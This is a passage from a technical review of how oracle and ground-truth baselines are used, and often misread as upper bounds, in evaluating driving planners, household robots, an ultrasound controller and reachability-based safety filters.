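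In the agent, a detector estimates the current regime, a generator produces scenarios of future returns for that regime, and an optimiser chooses a portfolio from the scenarios. The detector is poor, recognising 54% of crisis days at best and only 7% when extreme losses are more common. But the generator loses most of the regime signal, so the experiment measured the benefit of better detection for an agent whose portfolios depend little on the detected regime.

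Two replacements give four possible systems, and the audit covers three.

| | Learned generator | Clean historical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated regime | the agent as built | not tested |
| True regime | no detectable change | a further gain of 0.68 |

Testing the remaining system would settle the question. If it scored about as well as the system with the 0.68 gain, the poor detector would be harmless. If it scored no better than the agent as built, good detection would be essential once the generator was fixed. The null result is compatible with both outcomes.

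Partial masking can also mislead an evaluator. Suppose a robot succeeds only when its perception and planner both work, the two fail independently, and perception works 60% of the time. If the planner works 90% of the time, perfect perception raises the success rate from 54% to 90%, which is easy to detect. If the planner works 10% of the time, perfect perception raises the success rate only from 6% to 10%. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the evaluator would probably report no effect, even though the original perception module is just as unreliable as in the first case.

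Evaluators can check for this by making a large change to the downstream component's input and seeing whether its output changes. Alzahrani did this with the optimiser, swapping boom scenarios for crisis ones. The optimiser's portfolio shifted 118% as much as the oracle's, in a broadly similar direction, so it would have used a good signal if it had received one. Evaluators can also repeat the replacement while replacing the downstream component too, which fills in the missing cell of the table.

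Repairs can also depend on each other. When Alzahrani corrected only the average returns that the generator passed on, the gain was +0.020 ± 0.206. Correcting only the scenarios gave +0.079 ± 0.066, and correcting both gave +0.221 ± 0.160. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, but with only six simulated markets, the true effects could easily be additive. Someone who tested one repair at a time and stopped at the first null result would have missed most of the combined gain.

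Finding no gain with an oracle shows that a component is fine only if the interval around the estimated gain is narrow enough to exclude a useful gain and the rest of the system can turn an improvement in that component into a better overall result.

### An oracle tied to one pipeline

*When and How Much to Imagine* seems to report a system that beats an oracle. AVIC-R, which answers spatial questions using imagined views, scored 77.3% unaided, above the paper's "selective imagination upper bound" of 75.3%.

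That oracle belongs to an older method called MindJourney, which generates imagined views for every question. The oracle uses those views only when they lead to a correct answer. On SAT-Real, a test set of 150 questions, the paper's baseline scored 62.0% without imagined views and 66.6% with MindJourney's. These scores correspond to 93 and 100 correct answers, and the oracle's score corresponds to 113. If the oracle is right whenever the baseline is right with or without the views, the views corrected 20 wrong answers and made 13 correct answers wrong.

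The oracle can only choose between two existing answers, so it fails on the 37 questions that the baseline got wrong both with and without MindJourney's views. AVIC-R plans its own camera movements, which produces different views and may let it answer some of those 37 correctly. According to the paper, the 75.3% applies only to MindJourney's fixed pipeline.

The scores of 77.3% and 75.3% aren't properly comparable. Both come from SAT-Real, but the base model may differ. AVIC-R uses a small trained model to plan the views and GPT-4o to answer. The oracle section doesn't name its base model, and its scores of 62.0% and 66.6% match none of the four models in the main results, where GPT-4o scores 60.3% and 69.3%. The difference between 77.3% and 75.3% is also only three questions, and no confidence interval is given. The paper therefore doesn't show, or claim, that its method beat the oracle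 on equal terms.

It does contain an oracle that is a valid upper bound for a narrower problem. The system used GPT-4o for both planning and answering, and generated five candidate sets of views per question. Choosing one at random gave 70.0% accuracy, a majority vote over the answers gave 75.3%, and using a model to score the views gave 77.3%. An oracle that counts a question as correct if any of the five candidates leads to the right answer reached 88.0%, which no rule for choosing among those five answers can exceed.

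Even this bound may be too generous to be useful. Some of the questions have only two options, such as whether to rotate left or right. Five independent random guesses would include the right answer to such a question 97% of the time. An oracle that selects by the correct label gets credit for lucky guesses that no real selection rule could distinguish from well-founded answers.

### Driving planners that read ground truth

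Driving research has many planners that read the true state of the road and lose to systems with cameras.

#### CARLA

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested five planners on the 220 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA. Each planner had access to ground truth about the positions and recent movements of other road users, the lanes, the traffic lights and the route. The best planner, PLUTO, had a driving score of 64.7. Two camera-based systems, SimLingo and HiP-AD, scored 85.1 and 86.8.

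This comparison isn't controlled, because the paper doesn't establish that the camera systems had the same training data, but it does show that 64.7 isn't an upper bound. The rule-based experts in *LEAD*, which also read the simulator state, scored about 97 on Bench2Drive.

The planners' scores depended heavily on how they received the facts. Diffusion Planner scored 37.8 when it sampled points along each full lane and 58.8 when the lanes were first cropped to the area around the car. CARLA has many long lanes, and sampling all of a long lane leaves few points near the car. Of two otherwise matched networks, the one that received the scene as a coloured map scored 51.1, and the one that received it as 38 separate black-and-white layers scored 41.3. If an evaluator had used any one of these as "the oracle", its score would mostly have reflected its input format.

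*Bench2Drive-Plan* also swapped the inputs of PLUTO and VAD, an older camera-based system. Giving VAD ground truth raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8, and replacing PLUTO's ground truth with VAD's learned perception lowered PLUTO's score from 64.7 to 61.4. *Bench2Drive-Plan* concludes that ground truth gives no large inherent advantage in this setting.

That claim seems too strong if it is meant to apply beyond these two planners. The paper raised VAD's score to 56.4 with cameras alone by changing how VAD represents its path, how much weight training gives to planning errors, and which uncertain detections it ignores. So VAD's original planner was a bottleneck and may have masked much of the value of ground truth. Giving ground truth to the improved version would test this, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

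Another experiment added images from a front camera to the five ground-truth planners. In CARLA, four got slightly worse, by up to 2.8 points. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving data, three of the five improved, one by 6.9 points.

The NAVSIM result casts doubt on the assumption that an oracle has all the information available to the system it is compared with. Ground truth in a real-world dataset is a list of annotated objects and lanes. A photograph may show something useful that isn't on the list, which would give a camera-based system information the oracle lacks. The evidence is only suggestive, since the planner that gained most was also the weakest, and the image may have given it the same facts in a more usable form.

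#### nuPlan

Evaluators also often use a recorded human drive as a reference. The nuPlan benchmark turns real driving logs into 15-second simulations in which the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the tested car. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives these scores out of 100 for the standard Val14 set and a harder set, Test14-hard.

| Driver | Val14, recorded traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | Hard set, recorded traffic | Hard set, reactive traffic |
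|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| DriveRL with search | 95.5 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and DriveRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, both read the true scene. On the hard set with recorded traffic, DriveRL scores 26 points higher, so a ceiling based on PDM-Closed would be at least 26 points too low. DriveRL isn't optimal either. Searching over 64 candidate actions at each step raised its average across six tests from 93.0 to 93.6.

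The human reference, a replay of a recorded drive, scores 13 points lower on Val14 when the traffic reacts than when the traffic is replayed too. The drop is weak evidence about human driving, since a replay keeps to its recorded path and can't brake for a car that now behaves differently. That path fits the recorded traffic because the human and the other drivers were on the road together, so the replay benefits from information about the future only while the other cars move as recorded.

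#### NAVSIM

NAVSIM is the clearest case of camera-based systems passing both references. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, a planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulated car follows it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

*NC* × *DAC* × (5 *EP* + 5 *TTC* + 2 *C*) / 12.

*NC* is for avoiding at-fault collisions, *DAC* for staying on the drivable area, *EP* for progress, *TTC* for keeping a safe time to collision, and *C* for comfort. *DriveZero* gives these averages on the main test set, navtest:

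| Driver | Input | No collision | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | ground truth | 94.6 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |
| Human | recorded drive | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveRL | ground truth | 99.8 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | cameras | 99.2 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

DriveZero-Scale, a camera system that learned from DriveRL's driving, beats the human by half a point. Almost all of the human's lost points are for progress, which has a weight of 5/12, so a 12.5-point shortfall there lowers the overall score by 5.2 points. DriveZero-Scale makes more progress than the human but does worse on collisions and safe distances, the two measures that matter most for safety.

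The progress measure also depends on PDM-Closed, one of the other references. *FlowR2A* (2026) notes that the official scorer runs PDM-Closed in each scene and uses its path to normalise progress. PDM-Closed therefore gets almost full marks for progress by construction, and the human loses points for making less progress than this rule-based planner, even though the planner has more collisions. A different reference planner would change the human score that is treated as a ceiling.

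*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes navtest as largely saturated and uses navhard, a harder test from the second version of NAVSIM. Navhard has a second stage that starts from altered vehicle positions, with synthetic camera views to match. Scores are much lower on navhard, but the camera system again outscores the oracles. DriveZero-Scale scores 57.1 from cameras, while PDM-Closed scores 56.6 from ground truth and DriveRL, the privileged teacher of DriveZero-Scale, scores 55.6.

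These margins are small and come without confidence intervals, but the subscores suggest why a student might outscore its teacher. DriveRL does very badly on extended comfort, scoring 18.2 and 10.9 in the two stages against the student's 44.4 and 44.0. DriveRL had more information about the road, but it learned to maximise its own reward. The student's training was closer to the test because it also learned to predict components of the original NAVSIM score for each path it considers, and it picks the path with the highest prediction. The student had 237,000 additional simulated training scenes, without which it scored 51.5.

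In this version of the benchmark, the scorer cancels a penalty when the human reference driver committed the same violation in that scene, according to *Adaptive-WAM* (2026). This is sensible when the rule is wrong for the scene, for instance if everyone has to cross a line to pass a parked van. But it also means the human can't lose points for violations the exemption covers, so the human's score on those rules isn't independent evidence of what is achievable.

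### Before calling an oracle a ceiling

A paper that presents an oracle's score as an upper bound should give readers enough detail to check each link in the chain. At a minimum it should state:

- what information the oracle receives, and whether this includes everything the tested system receives;
- which actions it may take, including resets and repeated attempts, and whether it has the same limits and costs as the system;
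- what it optimises, and whether that is the score in the results table;
- why anyone should think it is close to optimal, for instance a proof, an exhaustive search, or several strong solvers that stop improving with more computation;
- which base model, data and pipeline the bound applies to, if the oracle reuses parts of an existing system;
- how many runs the scores come from, with an interval for the paired difference.

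For most oracles in simulated driving and household robotics, nobody has proved optimality, and access to the ground truth doesn't guarantee it. Evaluators can instead run several privileged solvers and report the best result, while noting that the true upper bound may be higher. They can also compare the oracle with the tested system on each task. If the system solves tasks that the oracle fails, the oracle isn't an upper bound for those tasks, even if its average score is higher.

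An oracle that fails these checks can still be useful, because its score is a lower limit, up to sampling error, on what is possible with its information and actions. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists PDM-Closed and the human driver under the heading "privileged reference", next to camera-based systems that score as well or better. This label is more accurate than "upper bound" and would suit most oracles in this literature.

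## Ground-truth conditions in tests of embodied agents

An oracle that does not set an upper bound on performance can still help explain why a robot fails, provided that only the information the agent receives changes, but in published tests other conditions often change too.

### One fact at a time

Every agent in SCOPER already works with one oracle. A household robot needs a high-level system that decides what to do and a low-level system that moves the wheels and arms. Wei and colleagues replace the low-level system with a rule-based executor that plans paths through the house and changes the positions and states of objects directly in the simulator. When a model issues a command to close a drawer, the drawer closes unless the evaluators have scheduled a failure. All ten models share this executor, so their failures come from their own decisions rather than from poor grasping. The drawback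 is that the scores don't measure motor control.

Wei and colleagues considered a perception oracle, a verification oracle and one that stops a run at the right moment. The first two left the tasks, images, tools and call limits unchanged. The gains below are in percentage points, from starting success rates of 42.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Oracle | Ground truth supplied | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B | All ten models |
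|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | true states and relations of all visible objects | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.1 to +3.6 |
| Verification | whether the last action had its intended effect | +6.8 | +11.5 | +6.8 to +12.4 |
| Stopping | the moment when the goal is first met | at most +11.7 | at most +10.3 | at most +9.0 to +11.7 |

A model succeeds only if it stops while the goal is met, so a model that turns off the faucet but then continues until it runs out of calls has failed. For the stopping oracle, Wei and colleagues calculated, without new runs, how many runs would have succeeded if they had ended as soon as the goal was met. This oracle can't help a model that stops before meeting the goal, which is how 30% to 55% of failed runs end. Measuring the effect of these early stops would require a different oracle that prevents them.

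None of these results count towards the models' ranking, which uses images alone. Wei and colleagues withhold reports of success and failure because real low-level controllers rarely give them and because judging outcomes from images is one of the abilities being tested.

The two oracles supply very different messages, so the larger gain from verification isn't enough to rank the two abilities. The verification oracle gives the model what it needs for its next decision, which is whether to try again or move on. The perception oracle describes everything in view, most of it irrelevant, and nothing in the next room. Its description often contains the same information, however. If the faucet is in view after the robot tries to turn it off, the faucet's true state shows whether the attempt worked. Some of the difference in gains is therefore probably due to how easily the models can use each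 message.

Some models also repeated an action after the verdict showed that it had failed. With oracle verification, 22% to 26% of failed runs still contained at least three identical calls in a row, compared with about a third without it.

The oracles' gains also aren't upper limits on what better engineering could achieve. Wei and colleagues built a framework around the models that uses no privileged information. It keeps a list of requirements with the images that support each one, compares images from before and after each action, and limits retries. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by 18.8 points, more than any of the three oracles did. For GPT-6 Astra it added only 4.8 points, less than oracle verification alone. The before-and-after comparison is the deployable counterpart of oracle verification. It contributed 3.1 points for Qwen3.8-27B (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.2) within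 the full framework, while oracle verification added 11.5 points to the plain agent. These figures are only roughly comparable because the settings differ, but they suggest that a real component may capture only a fraction of an oracle's gain.

A model's starting success rate also affects how many points it can gain or lose. SCOPER has 180 tasks with a scheduled problem, such as a slipped grasp, each with a twin in which the problem never occurs. The problems lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 72.8% to 59.6% and that of Molmo2-ER-4B, a small model for robots, from 11.7% to 9.4%. Both models lost about a fifth of their successes, but the weaker model looks much more robust in points because it had few successes to lose. In runs where the problem actually occurred, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time and Molmo2-ER-4B 16.4%.

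### Swapping the planner

An evaluator can also replace the whole planner with an oracle and keep everything else the same. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) does this with a simulated arm that has to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. One planner is Llama-3, an open-weight language model. The other is a script that reads the block's true position and lists the standard moves. Each of the 75 language-model runs has a matching script run with the same random seed, block position, robot, controller, injected fault and safety monitor.

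| Condition | Runs per planner | Script succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed position data | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Arm's target shifted | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay and slip together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan text | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

The matched runs show that the language model isn't to blame for the dropped blocks. The seed determines whether the grip slips, and the script dropped the block in exactly the same runs. A different plan of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

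The whole 20-point difference comes from the corrupted plans. The language model writes its plan as JSON, a structured text format. The fault deletes required fields or breaks the syntax, so a checker rejects the plan and the arm doesn't move. The script passes its plan directly to the controller, so by design this fault can't affect it. If Joy had sent the script's plan through the same text format, it would presumably have failed too. He therefore attributes the difference to the interface rather than the model's reasoning. The fault may also have been harsher than intended. By the stated formula, the mildest setting corrupts a plan 46% of the time, yet all five runs failed. The probability of that is about 2% if the runs are independent.

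Joy also concludes that the language model has no intrinsic reasoning deficit under the physical faults, because the two planners had identical outcomes in the other 60 pairs. This conclusion goes too far because those pairs hardly test reasoning. The language model receives the block positions as text, so the oracle has almost no advantage in information. The delay made the reported height wrong by 2.5 cm, which the gripper could tolerate. This error was the same at all three severity levels because the simulator had only half a second of history to draw on. The runs also aren't fully independent, since under the shifted target all five repeats in each setting ended with exactly the same placement error.

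Neither planner takes new observations after making its plan. Joy wants the baseline to identify disturbances that would defeat any competent controller, but the script's failures show only that a fixed plan fails. A competent controller might pick up a dropped block, or detect that the arm keeps missing and correct for it.

Success rates also hid a difference that matters for safety, because both planners scored zero at the low and middle settings. At those settings, the safety monitor recorded an incident only for the language model. With the target shifted by the middle amount, the block ended 22 cm from the centre of the zone under the script and 32 cm under the language model.

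### Reading the steps of a ladder

*USB Gym* divides the gap between a perfectly informed ultrasound controller and a motionless probe into several steps, whereas a comparison with one oracle gives only a single gap. Its 60 shared episodes cover six patients, two organs and five target views. In each episode, the probe has 12 moves to reach the target view, and the score is its remaining distance from that view.

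| Version | Information used | Final distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose oracle | exact motion to the target | 1.5 |
| Search | true organ outlines, with a preview of candidate moves | 8.6 |
| Controller with true outlines | organ outlines from the CT scan | 11.7 |
| Controller with learned outlines | outlines drawn by a trained model | 13.1 |
| Fixed sweep | none | 15.5 |
| No motion | none | 16.0 |

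The difference between two neighbouring rows measures the value of information to a controller only if nothing else changes between them. The pose oracle and the controller with true outlines also differ in method. The pose oracle carries out a calculated motion, while the controller estimates the motion from the area and centre of each organ, using a linear formula with a small learned correction. The 10.2 mm difference between them therefore reflects both the information and the method.

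The search helps separate the two. It tries possible moves in the simulator and makes the one that brings the current view closest to the target view, using the true outlines and the image to compare them. It never reads the target's position, yet it ends about 3 mm closer than the simple controller. A more powerful search, run with one random seed, reached 7.0 mm. Both searches can preview a move before making it, which a real probe cannot do, but they still show that the controller leaves useful information in the outlines unused. For all 60 targets, *USB Gym* also found no position at least 5 mm away that matched almost as well as the target itself. Ambiguous views are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 10.2 mm.

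In the standard simulator, the controller with learned outlines ended 1.4 mm farther from the target than the one with true outlines, but the difference was 4.8 to 5.3 mm with three other ways of drawing the ultrasound image. The standard simulator uses the true organ labels to draw the texture of each tissue, so some of the correct answer leaks into the image that the trained model has to outline. With the other three, the controller with learned outlines ended 16.5 to 16.9 mm from the target, no better than a probe that never moved. The controllers were also fitted separately to each kind of outline, and *USB Gym* warns that the difference doesn't estimate the gain from better outlines.

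All the moving versions share another privilege. The simulated probe presses against a flat surface whose position and angle come from the target view, so the surface guides the probe. Without that surface, the controller with true outlines ended 2.7 to 3.0 mm farther from the target. A ladder fairly compares only what differs between versions, and information they all share can still inflate every score.

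An evaluator who wants to interpret the performance difference between two conditions as the value of information should use the same type of controller in both, train both versions with equal effort, and repeat the comparison with a stronger controller. If the difference shrinks with the stronger controller, part of the original difference came from the control method, not the information.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge's privileged track

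The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, had a separate track for privileged information in 2025. That year's *Evaluation and Rules* allowed policies in this track to query the simulator for any fact, including the positions of target objects and the robot's location in the house. Policies in the standard track could use colour images, depth and the robot's joint readings, as well as some ground truth in the form of the outlines and identities of objects in view. Both tracks allowed any privileged information during training.

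The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* has 18 entries for 2025, three of them privileged. The challenge ranks entries by Q, the average share of a task's goal conditions that the robot has met by the end. On the organisers' secret test cases, the best standard entry scored 0.260 and the best privileged entry scored 0.095. Access to true object positions appears to have made the robots perform worse.

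The typical entries show the opposite pattern. On the public test cases, the median privileged entry scored 0.075 and the median standard entry 0.009, so one could equally claim that access raised scores eightfold. Neither comparison measures the effect of access, because no team appears in both tracks. The teams also differed in models, data and effort, and four of the 15 standard entries scored zero.

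Since extra information can't lower the best possible score, the privileged track's 0.095 reflects the three entries and not the limits of their information.

Privileged information may also have helped less in this test than it would have in an unfamiliar house. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's rule updates (2025) said that only the robot's starting position and the positions of task-relevant objects would vary. The background stayed the same. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry, adds that the test included no unfamiliar object categories. With 200 demonstrations per task, a policy could learn where the fridge was. The winning team also listed obstacles that knowing true positions doesn't remove. For example, Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* mentions that the training data contained only successful demonstrations,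 so it had no examples of recovering from mistakes.

In 2026 the BEHAVIOR Challenge's organisers dropped the privileged track, and that year's *Evaluation and Rules* also banned true outlines during evaluation. Scores still rose, and a ceiling based on the 2025 privileged entries would have been far too low. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winners raised their learned policy's score from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 tasks common to both years, even though the time limit had fallen from twice the average human time to one and a half times. The new score is nearly four times the best privileged score of 2025. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second in 2026, which scored 0.615 across all 100 tasks, half of them new, from the robot's own sensors.

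Larchenko and colleagues replaced their learned policy on 14 tasks with a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra, and the average score on those tasks rose from 0.108 to 0.639. They had chosen the tasks because the agent did better on them in their own trials, so the average gain across all tasks would be smaller. Still, the result shows how much a change of method can raise scores without access to the simulator's state.

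The organisers could measure how much privileged access helps by asking each team to enter the same system twice, with and without the extra facts, and comparing the two versions on identical test cases. Each team would need to train both versions with similar care, since a policy that has never seen object positions in training won't have learned to use them.

### When the oracle succeeds but the task is unfair

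SCOPER checks solvability by keeping only the tasks that the privileged teacher completes. This shows that a solver that knows the state can complete them, but a further check is needed for an agent that has to find out the state.

Suppose a robot must leave a storeroom with the heater off. The heater is behind shelving, and neither it nor its glow appears in any image the robot can take. A button by the door toggles the heater, which starts on in half the episodes. The teacher reads the heater's state, presses the button only when necessary, and succeeds every time, so the task passes the solvability check. But the robot receives the same images whether the heater is on or off, so it can't tell whether to press the button and succeeds half the time, however capable it is.

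The teacher's success shows that for every state there is a sequence of actions that works, but a fair task needs a single policy that works for all the states the agent can't tell apart. An invisible hazard makes the task unfair when different hidden states require different actions. If the button could only turn the heater off, the robot could succeed by pressing it every time, without knowing whether the heater was on.

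If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks were like the storeroom with the two-way button, the teacher would score 100% and a perfect agent 95%, and the 5-point gap would look like a flaw in the agent. The effect on behaviour could be worse, because such tasks can reward guessing. If the heater started on in 90% of episodes, a robot that always pressed the button would score 90%, but it would turn on a heater that had been safely off in the other 10%. A robot that instead reported that it couldn't check the heater would usually fail, because SCOPER and similar benchmarks score the simulator's final state, not the agent's report. An evaluator who keeps such a task should give credit for that report.

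Evaluators can use simulation to find many of these tasks in advance. They can create two copies of a scene that differ only in the hidden fact, render images from every position the robot can reach, and compare them. If the images and all other sensor readings are identical, and stay identical whatever the robot does before it must commit to a choice, no agent can tell the copies apart. In SCOPER, the executor's text reply doesn't help either, because it reports only that a call has finished, even when the executor rejected the call. But a difference between the images doesn't prove that the task is fair, because it might be a few pixels that no realistic system would notice.

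A stricter check lets the teacher act on a hidden fact only after the robot's camera has shown it. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar by making their driving expert ignore road users outside the camera's view. If the restricted teacher succeeds within the normal limit on actions, that limit allows enough time to find the information as well as use it.

The designer can also specify how the agent is supposed to get the hidden information. *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark of ten simulated kitchen tasks, states for each task what is hidden and how the agent can reveal it, by searching, inspecting or testing. In some episodes an object starts outside every camera's view or under a cover. In the storeroom, the agent has no way to get the information, and a designer who had tried to specify one would have found the problem.

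The most direct evidence that SCOPER is mostly fair comes from the ten people who tried it. Between them they played every task once in each of the benchmark's two modes and failed 78 of 1,740 attempts. Wei and colleagues traced none of the failures to an ambiguous instruction or success condition. However, one attempt per mode can't show whether a task is reliably solvable or the player guessed luckily. In the mode where players name objects, people failed 4.6% of the tasks. If all those failures came from tasks with a 50% chance of success, about 9% of the benchmark could consist of such tasks. There is no sign that it does. A few more attempts at the doubtful tasks, with the hidden state varied, would settle the matter, because the success rate on a task like the storeroom would stay near 50% no matter who played.

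## Safety filters compared with filters that read the true state

Researchers often compare a camera-based safety filter, which replaces actions that would lead to failure, with one that reads the true state. For very simple systems, they can also calculate the correct response exactly, which shows how far even the filter that reads the true state falls short.

### The point of no return

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tested filters on a simulated car. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can go straight or turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. Its state *s* is two coordinates and a heading. It must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m.

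The failure set contains every state in which the car is inside the obstacle. A margin function ℓ(*s*) is negative inside this set and zero or positive outside it. Here, ℓ is the car's squared distance from the obstacle's centre, minus 0.5².

A filter has to act before the car reaches the failure set. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, so if the car is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle, the centre of its turning circle is 0.8 m to one side. To miss the obstacle, that point must be at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m from the obstacle's centre. By Pythagoras, the car has to start turning at least √(1.3² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.02 m from the obstacle's centre. If it gets any closer before turning, it will crash whatever it does, even though it may still be half a metre from the obstacle's edge. The unsafe set contains all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure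 set itself.

The safety value function *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it starts in *s* and steers as safely as possible. If *V*(*s*) is negative, even the best steering ends in a crash. The function satisfies a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

*V*(*s*) = min { ℓ(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }.

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the next state after action *a*. The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin after the best next action. Control engineers call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

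A common filter then accepts the proposed action if the next state has a value above a threshold ε, and otherwise takes the action that leads to the highest value. If the value function is exact, ε can be zero, because the system can still avoid failure from any state with a positive value, so the filter can wait until the last moment to intervene. Learned value functions contain errors, so designers set ε higher. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.4 in their experiments with robot arms.

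*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that decides whether an action is safe, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. Each part can fail separately. For example, the monitor may correctly detect danger but switch to a fallback policy that cannot get the system out of it.

How a filter intervenes also affects the result. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, it spilled sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm stalled instead. A filter that searched for the smallest sufficient change to each action also prevented every spill and raised the success rate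 to 80%. If an oracle and the tested filter intervene in different ways, the difference between their results doesn't measure the value of the oracle's extra information.

### An exact solution and a learned one

For a system with three state variables, a computer can divide the states into a grid and repeat the Bellman update until the values settle. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has a million points. The camera-based filter in the car experiment works with 544 variables, too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning instead.

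Reinforcement learning also requires a change to the equation. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, the original Bellman update isn't a contraction, meaning that it doesn't reliably bring different estimates closer together, so it makes a poor training target. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*s*) + γ min { ℓ(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }.

The discounted value approaches the original value as γ approaches 1, but it can have the wrong sign for any γ below 1. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure *n* steps ahead, and −1 from then on. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away, so a filter with ε = 0 would classify the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. With γ = 0.9999, which Kim and colleagues used for the pan of wax,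 the same error occurs only when the failure is more than about 6,900 steps away. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some discounted formulations change what the value function means.

A learned filter that reads the true state is therefore still an approximation. Its neural network may also fit the discounted equation badly.

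### One camera-based filter and two references

Nakamura and colleagues compared their camera-based filter with an exact grid solution and with a learned filter that had access to the true state, dynamics and margin function.

The camera-based filter receives a 128 × 128 image and the car's heading. Its world model is a pair of networks trained on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering. One network compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a latent, and the other predicts how the latent changes after an action. A classifier trained on labelled observations replaces the margin function. The filter learns its value function from drives that the world model simulates.

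| | Learned, true state | Learned, camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states called safe | 0.771 | 0.759 |
| Unsafe states called safe | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Safe states called unsafe | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Unsafe states called unsafe | 0.209 | 0.217 |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Crashes avoided from 250 safe starts | 246 | 240 |

The first four rows are shares of all states, taking the grid solution as correct. The F1 score combines the share of states called safe that really are safe with the share of safe states that the monitor recognises. The last row shows results for the fallback policy from 250 starting states in which the exact controller can always avoid the obstacle.

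The camera-based filter lost 10 of the 250 starts. The privileged filter lost four despite having the true state, so an imperfect solver alone can account for losses of that size. Comparing the camera-based filter only with the grid solution could therefore lead one to blame the camera for all ten losses. The difference between the two filters is six starts, or 2.4 percentage points.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute any loss relative to the privileged filter to the quality of the world model, because both filters use the same learning toolbox and settings. The main advantage of sharing a solver is that its usual errors affect both filters. The attribution is reasonable if "world model" includes the failure classifier, but it isn't exact, because the same solver may work less well with 544 inputs than with three. The two margin functions also differ in shape. The true margin changes gradually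 with distance, while a classifier's output tends to jump at the boundary. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows that such jumps make the learned value function less informative. Some of the six starts may therefore be due to how well the solver worked with its inputs. The comparison also gives no spread across training runs, and another run could easily change the difference.

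A privileged learned filter isn't a fixed standard either. *AnySafe* (2025) used a similar car and also checked its filters against a grid solution. Its filter with the true state kept the car safe in 96.0% of 250 runs that began from safe states. The camera-based filter here achieved the same rate, though the two tests weren't identical.

#### Missed dangers and false alarms

The two filters have almost equal F1 scores but make different errors. The camera-based filter missed fewer unsafe states (1.4%, compared with 5% for the privileged filter) but wrongly flagged more safe ones (2.7%, compared with 1%). Missing an unsafe state may let the car crash, while flagging a safe one only interrupts the car unnecessarily.

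F1 gives missed dangers and unnecessary interventions the same weight, which is hard to justify for a safety filter. On these figures, the camera-based monitor is the better choice if a missed danger is considered more than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention.

The privileged filter could have missed fewer dangers if its designers had raised its threshold, though it would then have interrupted more often. The result therefore doesn't mean that the image contained more information than the true state. A better comparison sets both filters to miss the same share of dangers and then counts their unnecessary interventions. The shares in the table are also calculated by weighting every state equally, although a car under normal control would rarely visit many of them.

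#### A task in which the camera sees enough

The image shows where the car is, the filter receives the heading separately, and the speed never changes, so the observations contain the whole state, up to the resolution of the image. The best possible filter using these observations must therefore be very close to the exact solution, and nearly all of the camera-based filter's shortfall comes from the method rather than from missing information. The experiment shows that this method can learn a good filter from images that contain the necessary information, but it doesn't test how the filter would perform without that information.

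A filter can also fail when the images are sufficient. Nakamura and colleagues trained another world model on drives in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

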